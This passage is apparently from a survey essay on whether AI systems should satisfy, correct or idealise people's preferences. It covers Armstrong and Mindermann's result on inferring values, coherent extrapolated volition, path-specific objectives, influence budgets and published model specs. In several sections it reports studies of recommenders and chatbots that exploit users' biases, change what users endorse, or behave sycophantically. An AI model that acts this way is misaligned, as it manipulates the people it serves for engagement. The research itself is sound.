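If Paul is right about transformative experiences, the adviser would need something close to first-hand experience of each life. But some experiences depend on ignorance. An Amish farmer's contentment may depend on never having lived any other way, and an adviser who remembers being a film star can't feel it as the farmer does. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, each will affect how he experiences the next. If he forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, his mind will be unlike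 any human's, and there is no reason to expect him to rank the lives in one stable order.

Sobel adds that the adviser might come to despise ordinary life. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. An adviser used to a far richer existence might feel the same about returning to ordinary life, and conclude that the person he was advising would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem about authority. How someone responds to information depends on their personality, so a person would have to change a great deal to appreciate every possible life. It is then unclear why the adviser's wishes should settle what is good for the original person. Murphy (1999) compares this to the objection that social contract theories fail because an agreement between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones. He also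 quotes Sobel's view that the limits full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

One can defend the theory by allowing it to leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified. The adviser would then need only enough knowledge for the decision at hand. This is a reasonable defence in the cases of Lonnie and Ron, but it means accepting that the theory may give no answer about marriage, children or a change of career, the decisions on which people most want advice.

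More information doesn't always help when a choice will change what a person wants. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a man who will regret his choice whether or not he marries. He knows what he will want in either case, but he has no fixed standard for judging the two lives, because his standard changes with the choice.

### Subtracting known biases from choices

Economists have tried a more modest approach than imagining a perfect adviser, which is to take people's actual choices and remove the effects of known biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, calling it preference purification after a phrase of Hausman's.

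In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a way for doctors to correct patients' preferences for error. Suppose an unconscious patient can't choose between treatments, but he once answered a survey about medical risks. His answers are inconsistent in ways that psychologists recognise, such as giving losses more weight than gains. The doctor estimates the size of these distortions and works out what the patient would choose without them.

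For example, a treatment might have a 60 per cent chance of adding 10 healthy years to the patient's life and a 40 per cent chance of taking away 8. If his answers imply that he counts losses double, the calculations are:

- As he answered: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 8 × 2) = −0.4, so he would refuse.
- Corrected: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 8) = +2.8, so the doctor treats him.

The correction treats the respondent's dread of loss as a mistake. His survey answers can't show whether it is one, or whether he simply cares more about keeping the years he expects to live than about gaining extra ones.

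The same difficulty arises in a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups would end up with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. An economist could decide that owning a mug inflates its value and divide the sellers' prices by about 2.3, or decide that people undervalue a mug until they have it and multiply the choosers' prices by the same number. Infante and colleagues point out that the inconsistency is not evidence that the sellers' prices are irrationally high or that the choosers' are irrationally low.

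### The rational agent inside the person

Purification makes sense if everyone has a consistent set of preferences underneath their biases. Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell, and that economists have never explained how this agent reasons or where its preferences come from.

They test the idea on a customer called Joe, who tends to take whichever food is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly what cream cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. If purification works, he should choose the same food wherever it is on the counter.

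Infante and colleagues see no reason why Joe must have a definite preference. He could know all the facts about health and pleasure and still not know how much pleasure is worth a given risk to his health. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no mistake by taking the cake because it is in front of him. Requiring him to always have a definite preference would only make him invent one, and we couldn't learn from it what he had wanted all along.

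Infante and colleagues doubt that a reflective system 2, like the one Kleinberg and his co-authors describe, can produce a full set of preferences by itself, since it probably evolved to assist the older, impulsive system. It therefore may not be the inner agent. They accept that dividing the mind in two may be a reasonable way to model an addict who keeps trying to quit. Unlike Joe, who has no plan about cake, the addict has a plan of his own for economists to respect.

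In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) argues that purifying preferences doesn't require assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On this view, economists can purify preferences by asking which ones would make the person's attitudes coherent.

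This avoids the doubtful psychology, but there is often more than one way to make attitudes coherent. A student who used the same figure for buying and selling the mug would be consistent whether she valued it at $3.12, $7.12, or anything in between.

Infante and colleagues do accept one kind of correction. In some energy markets, rival companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers pick a more expensive one by accident. Economists can safely call this a mistake because they can rank the tariffs by price without relying on the customer's judgment, but nobody has a comparable way to rank apples and cake.

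### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine could not work out from behaviour alone which of people's actions are mistakes, however long it watched them.

Their model describes a person with three objects. The policy π is what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is the process that turns wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. The person's behaviour is therefore

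p(R) = π

The machine has a perfect model of the person's policy, π, and must infer the planner, p, and the reward function, R, from it. More observation can't help, because the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

The first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour π whatever reward function it is given, so that planner paired with R fits the evidence exactly.

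The second result concerns opposites. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the negative of the person's real reward function, and the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A rational person with one set of preferences therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly irrational person with the opposite set. Suppose a woman plays chess well but sometimes overlooks a threat. Her moves fit at least four explanations:

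| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | She plans well but misses some threats |
| Reversed | To lose | She makes the moves that an ordinary player would make to win |
| Perfectly rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
| Aimless | Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |

A machine would give her useful help only if it accepted the ordinary explanation. If it accepted the reversed one, it would help her lose. If it took her to be perfectly rational, it would treat her blunders as moves she wanted as much as her best ones, and so find nothing to teach her.

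When rival explanations fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, since adding two minus signs to the program for one gives a program for the other.

The aimless and perfectly rational explanations are among the simplest possible. Any explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so it must contain at least roughly as much information as her behaviour does, and these two contain almost nothing else. The ordinary explanation also needs information about which moves were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex, but they don't prove this.

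The proofs also depend on the programming language, because a language could be designed to make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. They show that the ordinary and reversed explanations are then similar in length, but not equal. Even a small difference can matter, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference would make one explanation about a thousand times more likely than the other, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the true explanation is the shorter one.

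The errors could be very harmful. If the worst possible outcome for a person is 100 points below the best, then whatever the machine does, its actions will fall at least 50 points short of the best under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. The chess player's statement that she wants to win is also consistent with her wanting to lose, if she is as bad at reporting her aims as she is at achieving them.

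### The assumptions that restore an answer

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. A machine needs some of these too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, such as treating red-faced shouting as a sign that something is bad for the person shouting, or ranking moral values above matters of taste.

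Different assumptions lead to different preferences:

| Assumption | What it allows a machine to infer | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| People usually pick what they value more, apart from random slips | The chess player wants to win | Regular biases express values |
| Plans made in advance count more than choices made in the moment | The man who stays up late wants to sleep | His Sunday self knows best |
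| People regret only what was bad for them | A sent message was a mistake | Nobody has distorted their view of it |
| Moral values count more than tastes | A vegetarian who craves bacon wants to resist | Her principles are more truly hers than her appetite |

Reward models already depend on the first assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats a rater's mistakes as random. This assumption determines which of the rater's habits the model learns as preferences, though developers may not think of it as a judgment about values.

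The objection that these assumptions are ordinary psychology is fair for the reversed chess player, whom nobody takes seriously. Most chess players plainly seem to want to win, and a theorem that leaves this open may seem no more worrying than general scepticism about other minds. But people disagree about many real cases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether the patient's dread of loss is a bias or a value is a similar disagreement. More data about his choices won't settle it, because both sides already agree about what he would choose.

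Observing a person's reasoning could help identify what they want, but it also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and can lose only if her opponent has four tens. He bets confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she has calculated that four tens are unlikely. If she is in love with him and wants him to win, she has judged from his confidence that he has them. She calls in both cases, but someone who could read her reasoning could tell whether she wanted to win or lose. To read that reasoning from her brain, however, a researcher would first have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents her opponent's mood.

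Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions, combined with enough data, will solve the problem. But their result means that a developer can't avoid making those assumptions by letting the machine learn everything from behaviour.

### A model of someone's biases is also a guide to exploiting them

To subtract a person's biases, a system has to know what they are, and it could use the same knowledge to exploit that person. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each simulated user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. Users were more likely to finish a video that matched either, but they benefited only if it matched their preferences.

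| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything and maximises completed videos | 77% | −2.4 |
| Knows everything and picks what the user would like best | 46% | +3 |

A value of zero means the user would have done equally well doing something else. Both recommenders had the same information, so the difference comes entirely from their objectives.

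In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender that maximised completed videos but started out knowing only users' preferences did less harm at first. It then learned users' weaknesses from what they watched, and the value to them fell. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, rather than learn their biases first and deduce their values from those. The researchers wrote the rules for how users behaved, so the numbers have no meaning outside the simulation. Still, a company that builds a detailed model of its users' biases to correct for them would have to make sure that nobody later used the model to increase engagement.

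### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for correcting preferences comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition, or what he wants in a deeper sense, is for B.

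He then extends the idea to everyone. A powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a privileged objective.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

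- Spread means that the result is unpredictable. For example, Fred might become a different person depending on which of several careers he tries.
- Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might find a wish that emerged after centuries of development incomprehensible.

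As our predicted future selves grow more remote from us, Yudkowsky wants the system to become much more reluctant to act on their wishes than to heed their warnings. If those selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. When the predictions are too uncertain and the wishes too inconsistent, he wants the system to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

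Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point. The system would first work out what method of extrapolation people would want, and could then replace the original method with that one. He considered this safer than programming in a fixed list of moral principles, because the system could correct its designers' moral mistakes.

Critics doubt that extrapolating a person's preferences, meaning working out what he would want if he were better informed, leads to one result. The order in which he meets new arguments may affect which ones persuade him, so there may be many informed versions of him who disagree. Someone also has to choose his education. One designer might have him study science and another might send him to church, each expecting this to make him wiser. Letting his extrapolated self choose doesn't solve this, because the designer would already need a method of extrapolation to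 find out what that self would choose.

Rosati's objection applies here too. Fred can recognise himself in a version who knows where the diamond is, but he may have little in common with one who thinks a million times faster and has outgrown his beliefs. Yudkowsky accepts that a human helper should not act on such a distant extrapolation. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it". He thinks a superintelligent system calls for different precautions, partly because it could extrapolate far better than we can. But better predictions of what a greatly changed Fred would say don't give that Fred authority over the present one.

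Yudkowsky declared part of the essay obsolete before he had finished it and said he might abandon the whole idea within a year. In 2022 he wrote that extrapolated volition was an unworkable target for a first attempt at advanced AI, because it was far too complex to get right on the first try. It therefore describes what an ideal system might aim for, but it is not a specification that anyone could build to.

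### Are second-order preferences harder to manipulate?

A less speculative way to correct people's preferences is to use their own views about those preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures because they care about which of their desires move them to act. He gave the example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be ruled by that desire. A system that followed this second-order preference would help him resist the drug without needing an outside standard of what is good for him.

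Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order preference is just another preference, so it isn't obvious why it should override a first-order one. If it needs approval from a third-order preference, that one will need approval too. In practice people rarely go beyond the second order, but they can doubt what they want to want. A man raised to feel ashamed of being gay may want to lose his desire for other men, and the shame is a better candidate for correction than the desire.

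A more practical worry, which Bob's case has already raised, is that a system could change these second-order preferences too. Suppose a man watches three hours of videos a day but wishes he wanted only one. If the video service scores one point for each hour of viewing he endorses, it gets 1 point a day. It could raise its score to 3 by persuading him that relaxing is nothing to feel guilty about, so that he endorses all three hours. Using second-order preferences removes the incentive to make him watch more than he endorses, but adds an incentive to change what he endorses.

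Such changes would probably be difficult. A wish to be a patient father or an honest colleague is connected to a person's friendships, memories and other commitments, which would make it hard to change suddenly. People also notice some interference with their values. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants noticed altered moral and political answers more often than swapped photographs.

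But second-order preferences also get less correction from experience. Someone persuaded that a bad restaurant is good will find out otherwise when he eats there, while someone persuaded that ambition is shallow may never see clear evidence that he was wrong. Many people have also thought little about which desires they want to have, so a chatbot that raises the question may help create their answer. A single change can also affect many decisions. A user who comes to see himself as someone who trusts technology over people may hand it decisions about money, health and friends.

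It is therefore risky to assume that second-order preferences are safe from manipulation. To test this, researchers could ask people how much they use their phones, how much they want to, and how much they wish they wanted to. A chatbot could then argue against one of these preferences, chosen at random, and the researchers could check a month later which had changed. Until such evidence exists, developers have better grounds for relying on second-order preferences people held before using the system than on ones they formed while using it.

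### How much correction is defensible

Correcting a plain factual error is easy to defend. Ron wants to recover but is wrong about which medicine will help, so correcting him serves an aim he already has. Whether a medicine works also doesn't depend on what Ron values, and he can confirm the correction himself by listening to the evidence and changing his mind.

Developers can correct preferences for error without a theory of ideal preferences. A rater may prefer an answer without knowing that it contains a false claim, so a developer can point out the error before the rater chooses. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model. Such help brings the ratings closer to informed preferences, although a misleading criticism could move them further away.

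Correcting a bias is defensible when the person already disowns it. The addict who seeks treatment and the man who asks for a lock on his video app have said which of their choices they regard as lapses, so we can correct those choices without assuming a rational agent inside them. Correction is much harder to defend for the patient who dreads losses or the customer who takes the nearest cake, because neither has said that he is making a mistake.

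Full idealisation is the hardest correction to defend because it requires a developer to predict what someone would want after changes that no one has undergone, and the person can't check the prediction. Harsanyi himself describes informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. A company could attribute almost any wish to a user's ideal self and treat the user's objections only as evidence that he was not yet ideal.

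Even where a correction is sound, a system can apply it in different ways. For Fred, Yudkowsky's options include telling him where the diamond is, letting him look inside the boxes, handing him box B, and secretly moving the diamond into box A. Telling him or letting him look gives Fred a chance to say that he wanted box A for some other reason. Handing him box B or moving the diamond acts on a guess about his volition, which may be wrong, without first giving him that chance.

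Ron might hear the evidence about both medicines and still ask for B. A doctor may have good reasons not to prescribe it, but she would then be relying on her own judgment of what is good for him and should not claim to be giving him what he really prefers.

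## Aims and limits proposed in place of preference satisfaction

The doctor who refuses Ron a useless medicine can rely on her profession's standards for prescribing as well as her own judgment. Some critics of preference satisfaction want AI systems to follow similar standards. Others would give the systems a different goal, limit how much they may change people, or keep the goal of satisfying preferences but collect better evidence of what people prefer.

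| Proposal | What the system optimises or obeys | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based norms | Standards for an assistant, tutor or other role that the people affected have agreed on | Preferences that change, conflict or harm others |
| Accounts of human good | Goods such as health and friendship | Adaptive preferences |
| Limits on influence | Its usual objective, with no credit for changing people or a cap on how much it changes them | Systems that gain by changing preferences |
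| Better signals | Considered or delayed judgments by the same users | Impulsive choices and early approval |
| Developers' written rules | A published description of how the model should behave | Sycophancy and dependence |

### Norms that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. The assistant still has to learn what its user prefers, but it uses this knowledge to help the user rather than treating preferences as a quantity to maximise.

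In their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, and recognises that some options can't be compared. It helps people make informed choices, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. When Aneri chooses between the police and conservation, such an assistant could tell her what each job involves, suggest people to talk to, and leave the decision to her, without having to decide how much weight her future self should get. The ideal is less helpful when the assistant has to act, as it does when Alice asks for fast food after telling it to refuse such requests.

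Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. There is some evidence that the public can write usable rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Researchers trained one model on the rules with broad support and another on Anthropic's own rules. The two performed about equally well on general tests, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. The researchers did not test whether either model was better for its users. The votes were also stated preferences, so wording could have influenced them as it influences other survey answers.

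People may fail to agree on norms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this does little damage when a system barely affects outsiders, since each group can then run its own system. For other systems, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This approach shares a difficulty with idealised preferences, because a developer has to predict an agreement that nobody has made.

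A profession's norms can also be wrong. In a 1961 survey of American doctors by Donald Oken, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. A survey in 1950 had already found that most cancer patients wanted to know. In a similar survey of doctors in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. In this case, patients' stated preferences were a better guide than the profession's norms. AI assistants have no comparable tradition, so their developers have even more reason to let users challenge the norms the assistants follow.

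### Goods that people need whether or not they ask

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings. She argues that governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone. A capability is a real opportunity, and a person may choose not to use it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat. Securing people's capabilities therefore leaves them free to fast.

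An AI system could aim to expand what its users are able to do. That aim would remove the reward for lowering the unemployed man's expectations, because discouraging him would not get him better job offers.

Capabilities are hard to measure because they include things people could do but don't. Health economists use a questionnaire called ICECAP-A, which asks adults about five capabilities, including stability and attachment to other people. To decide how much each should count, researchers asked members of the British public which levels of capability they considered best and worst, so the weights still depend on preferences. The measure also relies on people's reports of their own lives, which low expectations can distort.

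Researchers have begun to test AI systems against lists of human goods. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models with 1,229 questions on seven areas, such as relationships, health and finances. The best model scored 72 out of 100. They combined the scores for each area with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 90 and 40 have an average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60.

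Models did particularly badly in one of the seven areas, faith and spirituality. Gloo, the company behind the test, provides technology to churches and other religious organisations. A secular company might have left faith out, which would not have been neutral either, and because of the geometric mean, this could have changed the overall scores considerably.

HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, covers 800 situations in which a chatbot's answer could affect someone's wellbeing. The group tested 15 models with their normal settings, with instructions to prioritise wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. Every model did better when told to prioritise wellbeing, but about two thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it. A good score under normal settings is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave once another company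 adds its own instructions.

Both tests use language models to grade whether advice looks good for people, but neither tracks whether the advice improves the lives of those who receive it. As with any other proxy, a developer could also over-optimise the benchmark by training a model to score highly on it. Kanwal and Tran call for benchmarks that measure a system's long-term effects on how people evaluate things. These would be much more informative than grading answers, but slower and more expensive.

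### Removing the reward for changing people

A developer could stop rewarding the system for changing people's preferences, instead of deciding which preferences are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it through deliberate manipulation. Political views are one possible example.

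The method uses a diagram of causes and effects. For a video service, the diagram might have four boxes: the system's choice, the programmes on screen, the viewer's tastes, and the reward, which is watch time. An arrow connects each cause to its effect. One path runs from the choice through the programmes to the reward, because people watch programmes they like. Another runs from the choice through the viewer's tastes to the reward, because someone whose tastes have narrowed may watch more. The system can have an incentive to control the viewer's tastes only if the diagram contains a path from the choice to the reward that passes through them.

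Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows that lead into tastes. The real viewer can still change, but training scores each action as if the viewer had the tastes that would have followed a default action. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' natural-shift objective, which uses inaction as the default. Suppose the default is to show varied programmes:

| Programmes shown | Watch time now | Later, with the tastes that really result | Later, with the tastes that follow the default | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
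|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow | 4 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

An ordinary system shows the narrow programmes because they make the viewer watch more later. A system with a path-specific objective is not rewarded for that increase, so it shows the varied ones.

The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but it doesn't prevent the system from changing them. If the narrow programmes earned 6 now instead of 4, their path-specific total would be 11. The system would show them for the immediate watch time, and the viewer's tastes would narrow as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the method safe only when the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but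 survives random fumbling.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to influences in many directions. Most experiments with people's feeds found small effects, which gives this some support. Taste in programmes seems easier to change, so the method may be less safe for the video service in the example.

Ignoring changes in people can also remove a useful restraint. In the earlier clickbait example, a reader who has lost trust gives lower scores to everything she sees afterwards. If the developer treats her trust as delicate, the system gets no penalty for losing it, so it chooses clickbait at once and earns about half as many points over ten steps as it would have with honest headlines. If the developer doesn't treat trust as delicate, the system has an incentive to protect it, but also to win it dishonestly.

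The calculation is hard to do for a real person because it combines the effects of one action with the tastes that would have followed another, and nobody ever experiences both. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments therefore cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, so a developer needs a causal model of the user and has to trust its assumptions. They prove that the incentive disappears, and they test the method in the simulated news service built by Krueger and his co-authors, but not on real users.

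### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow a system to change people's preferences within limits. At each time t, they measure the distance, Δ(t), between the preferences they expect a person to have with the system and those they expect under a baseline. A system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the total budget for influence, and δ is the largest distance allowed at any time.

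Suppose a man would normally spend 20 per cent of his viewing time on football, and over four weeks a recommender raises this to 22, 24, 26 and then 28 per cent. The weekly distances from his normal level are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, so the recommender is only just within a total budget of 20 and a weekly cap of 8. If his interest stays at 28 per cent for another week, the total rises to 28 and exceeds the budget, even though his preferences have stopped changing. Any lasting change, including a love of music that he is glad to have acquired, will eventually use up a fixed budget.

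Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how quickly preferences change, but as written it limits the distance at any one time, so the recommender could move the man's interest by 8 points in the first week. A separate limit on the change from one week to the next would fix this.

The harder problem is choosing the baseline, which determines how much of the change in what a person cares about counts as the system's influence. For an adult's video feed, the baseline might be what would happen with very little intervention. For a child learning mathematics, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, who also changes what the child cares about.

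A baseline of no intervention protects bad preferences as well as good ones, because the formula measures only how far preferences move from the baseline, not whether they improve. If a gambler would otherwise keep gambling, helping him lose interest uses up the budget just as getting someone else addicted does. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

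They therefore combine the budget with other constraints. For example, a system should not increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. This constraint would count against turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, however small the change in his preferences. Applying it requires judging what is factually wrong, but not what Bob should value.

The proposal is a mathematical sketch that does not specify the budget, the cap or the measure of distance. The closest evidence is a simulation in which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalised a recommender for shifting users' preferences, which reduced engagement somewhat. A company would have to accept a similar loss to find out whether real users benefit.

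### Asking the same people at a better time

Platforms have tried to improve their signals without adopting a theory of welfare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes what researchers and platform employees knew by early 2024. It draws on published or leaked evidence and on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute.

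The participants generally agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but that adding measures of quality can keep them coming back for longer. For example, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

Facebook found a similar pattern when it removed some quality measures for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. A test that short could have led YouTube to reject its improvement and Facebook to leave the quality measures out.

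These results support using delayed measures, but they only measure retention, which is whether people keep using a platform. People also keep using products they wish did not exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can affect how often users experience problems such as harassment, but rarely affect wellbeing or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect.

Surveys about particular posts get closer to considered preferences. A platform might ask whether a post was worth the user's time, then train a model to predict the answer for posts it hasn't asked about. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Platforms can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority produces most clicks and comments. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted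 for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A feed that relied heavily on such predictions would often be wrong about what a particular user considered worthwhile.

Users can also write rules for their own feeds, but few do so when the controls are on a separate page. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that prompts people while they watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user might ask to see more science facts and fewer video games. The extension sometimes asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, and it suggests new ones based on what the user watches or dislikes.

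Compass then counteracts the habits that YouTube's algorithm would otherwise learn from. If too few recent videos match what the user asked for, Compass searches for suitable ones and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab. It can also insert videos directly into the feed or remove unwanted ones.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version. In the simpler version, people could write the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, but had to press a button each time to have the system readjust their recommendations.

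| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to written preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that matched what they asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and spending their time well, but these differences were not statistically significant. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they kept out videos people wanted to avoid.

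Much of the improvement in people's feeds may have come from automation. Compass users' feeds matched their preferences well from the start and did not steadily improve as they refined them. People with the simpler version made fewer than two manual requests each on average, and one forgot the system existed. The simpler version might have done nearly as well if it had adjusted recommendations automatically.

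The study was small, and Barua and colleagues, who recruited participants through personal contacts at a university, describe the results as suggestive. Participants wrote mostly about topics they wanted to see and seldom about compulsive use or the pace of videos, though a feed full of good science videos can still keep someone up too late. The suggestions could also shape the preferences that Compass then satisfies, since people added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed.

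### Rules that developers write

The main AI companies now publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a greatly expanded version in January 2026. Both companies use these documents in training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery. In the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that an assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is engaging, and that people return to such a person because they get something of value, not because they feel compelled to.

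The companies also take similar positions on autonomy. OpenAI instructs its models to point out briefly when a request may conflict with a user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing while respecting their right to make choices about their own lives. Under either document, Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier request and then order the fast food if she still wanted it.

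OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which treats relationships with other people as worth protecting and is meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's main test is whether a person would "endorse this reliance on reflection". Someone who only needs working code may be happy never to learn programming, while a student who wants to become a programmer may not want Claude to do all her exercises. Anthropic's test adapts better to individuals, but it requires Claude to predict what each person would prefer on reflection.

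In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97 per cent of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. The improvement suggests that training can change this behaviour substantially, but OpenAI wrote the standard and used its own automated graders, and outsiders can't tell how well the test represents ordinary use.

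In December 2025, Anthropic published a test in which newer models continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic attributed this partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. The results show how difficult the aim is when a conversation has already gone wrong, but they don't measure the effect of the new constitution, which came shortly after the test.

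Written rules also leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) created more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between competing values. Requests on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed were 5 to 13 times more likely to lead to frequent violations of the Model Spec. The language models that judged the answers also often disagreed about whether they complied. A company that lists both respect for autonomy and protection of long-term wellbeing as aims still has to decide which should prevail when they conflict, as they easily can.

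Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them and test whether models follow them, which is difficult to do with a reward model. But the company still writes the rules, can change them when it likes, and earns money when people use its product. Users who dislike a rule can complain or stop using the product, but they can't vote to change it.

### The case for learning each person's preferences

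Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that many failures come from using the wrong people's preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that ordinary RLHF trains models for an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent want more caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. A model that learned each user's preferences could serve both groups.

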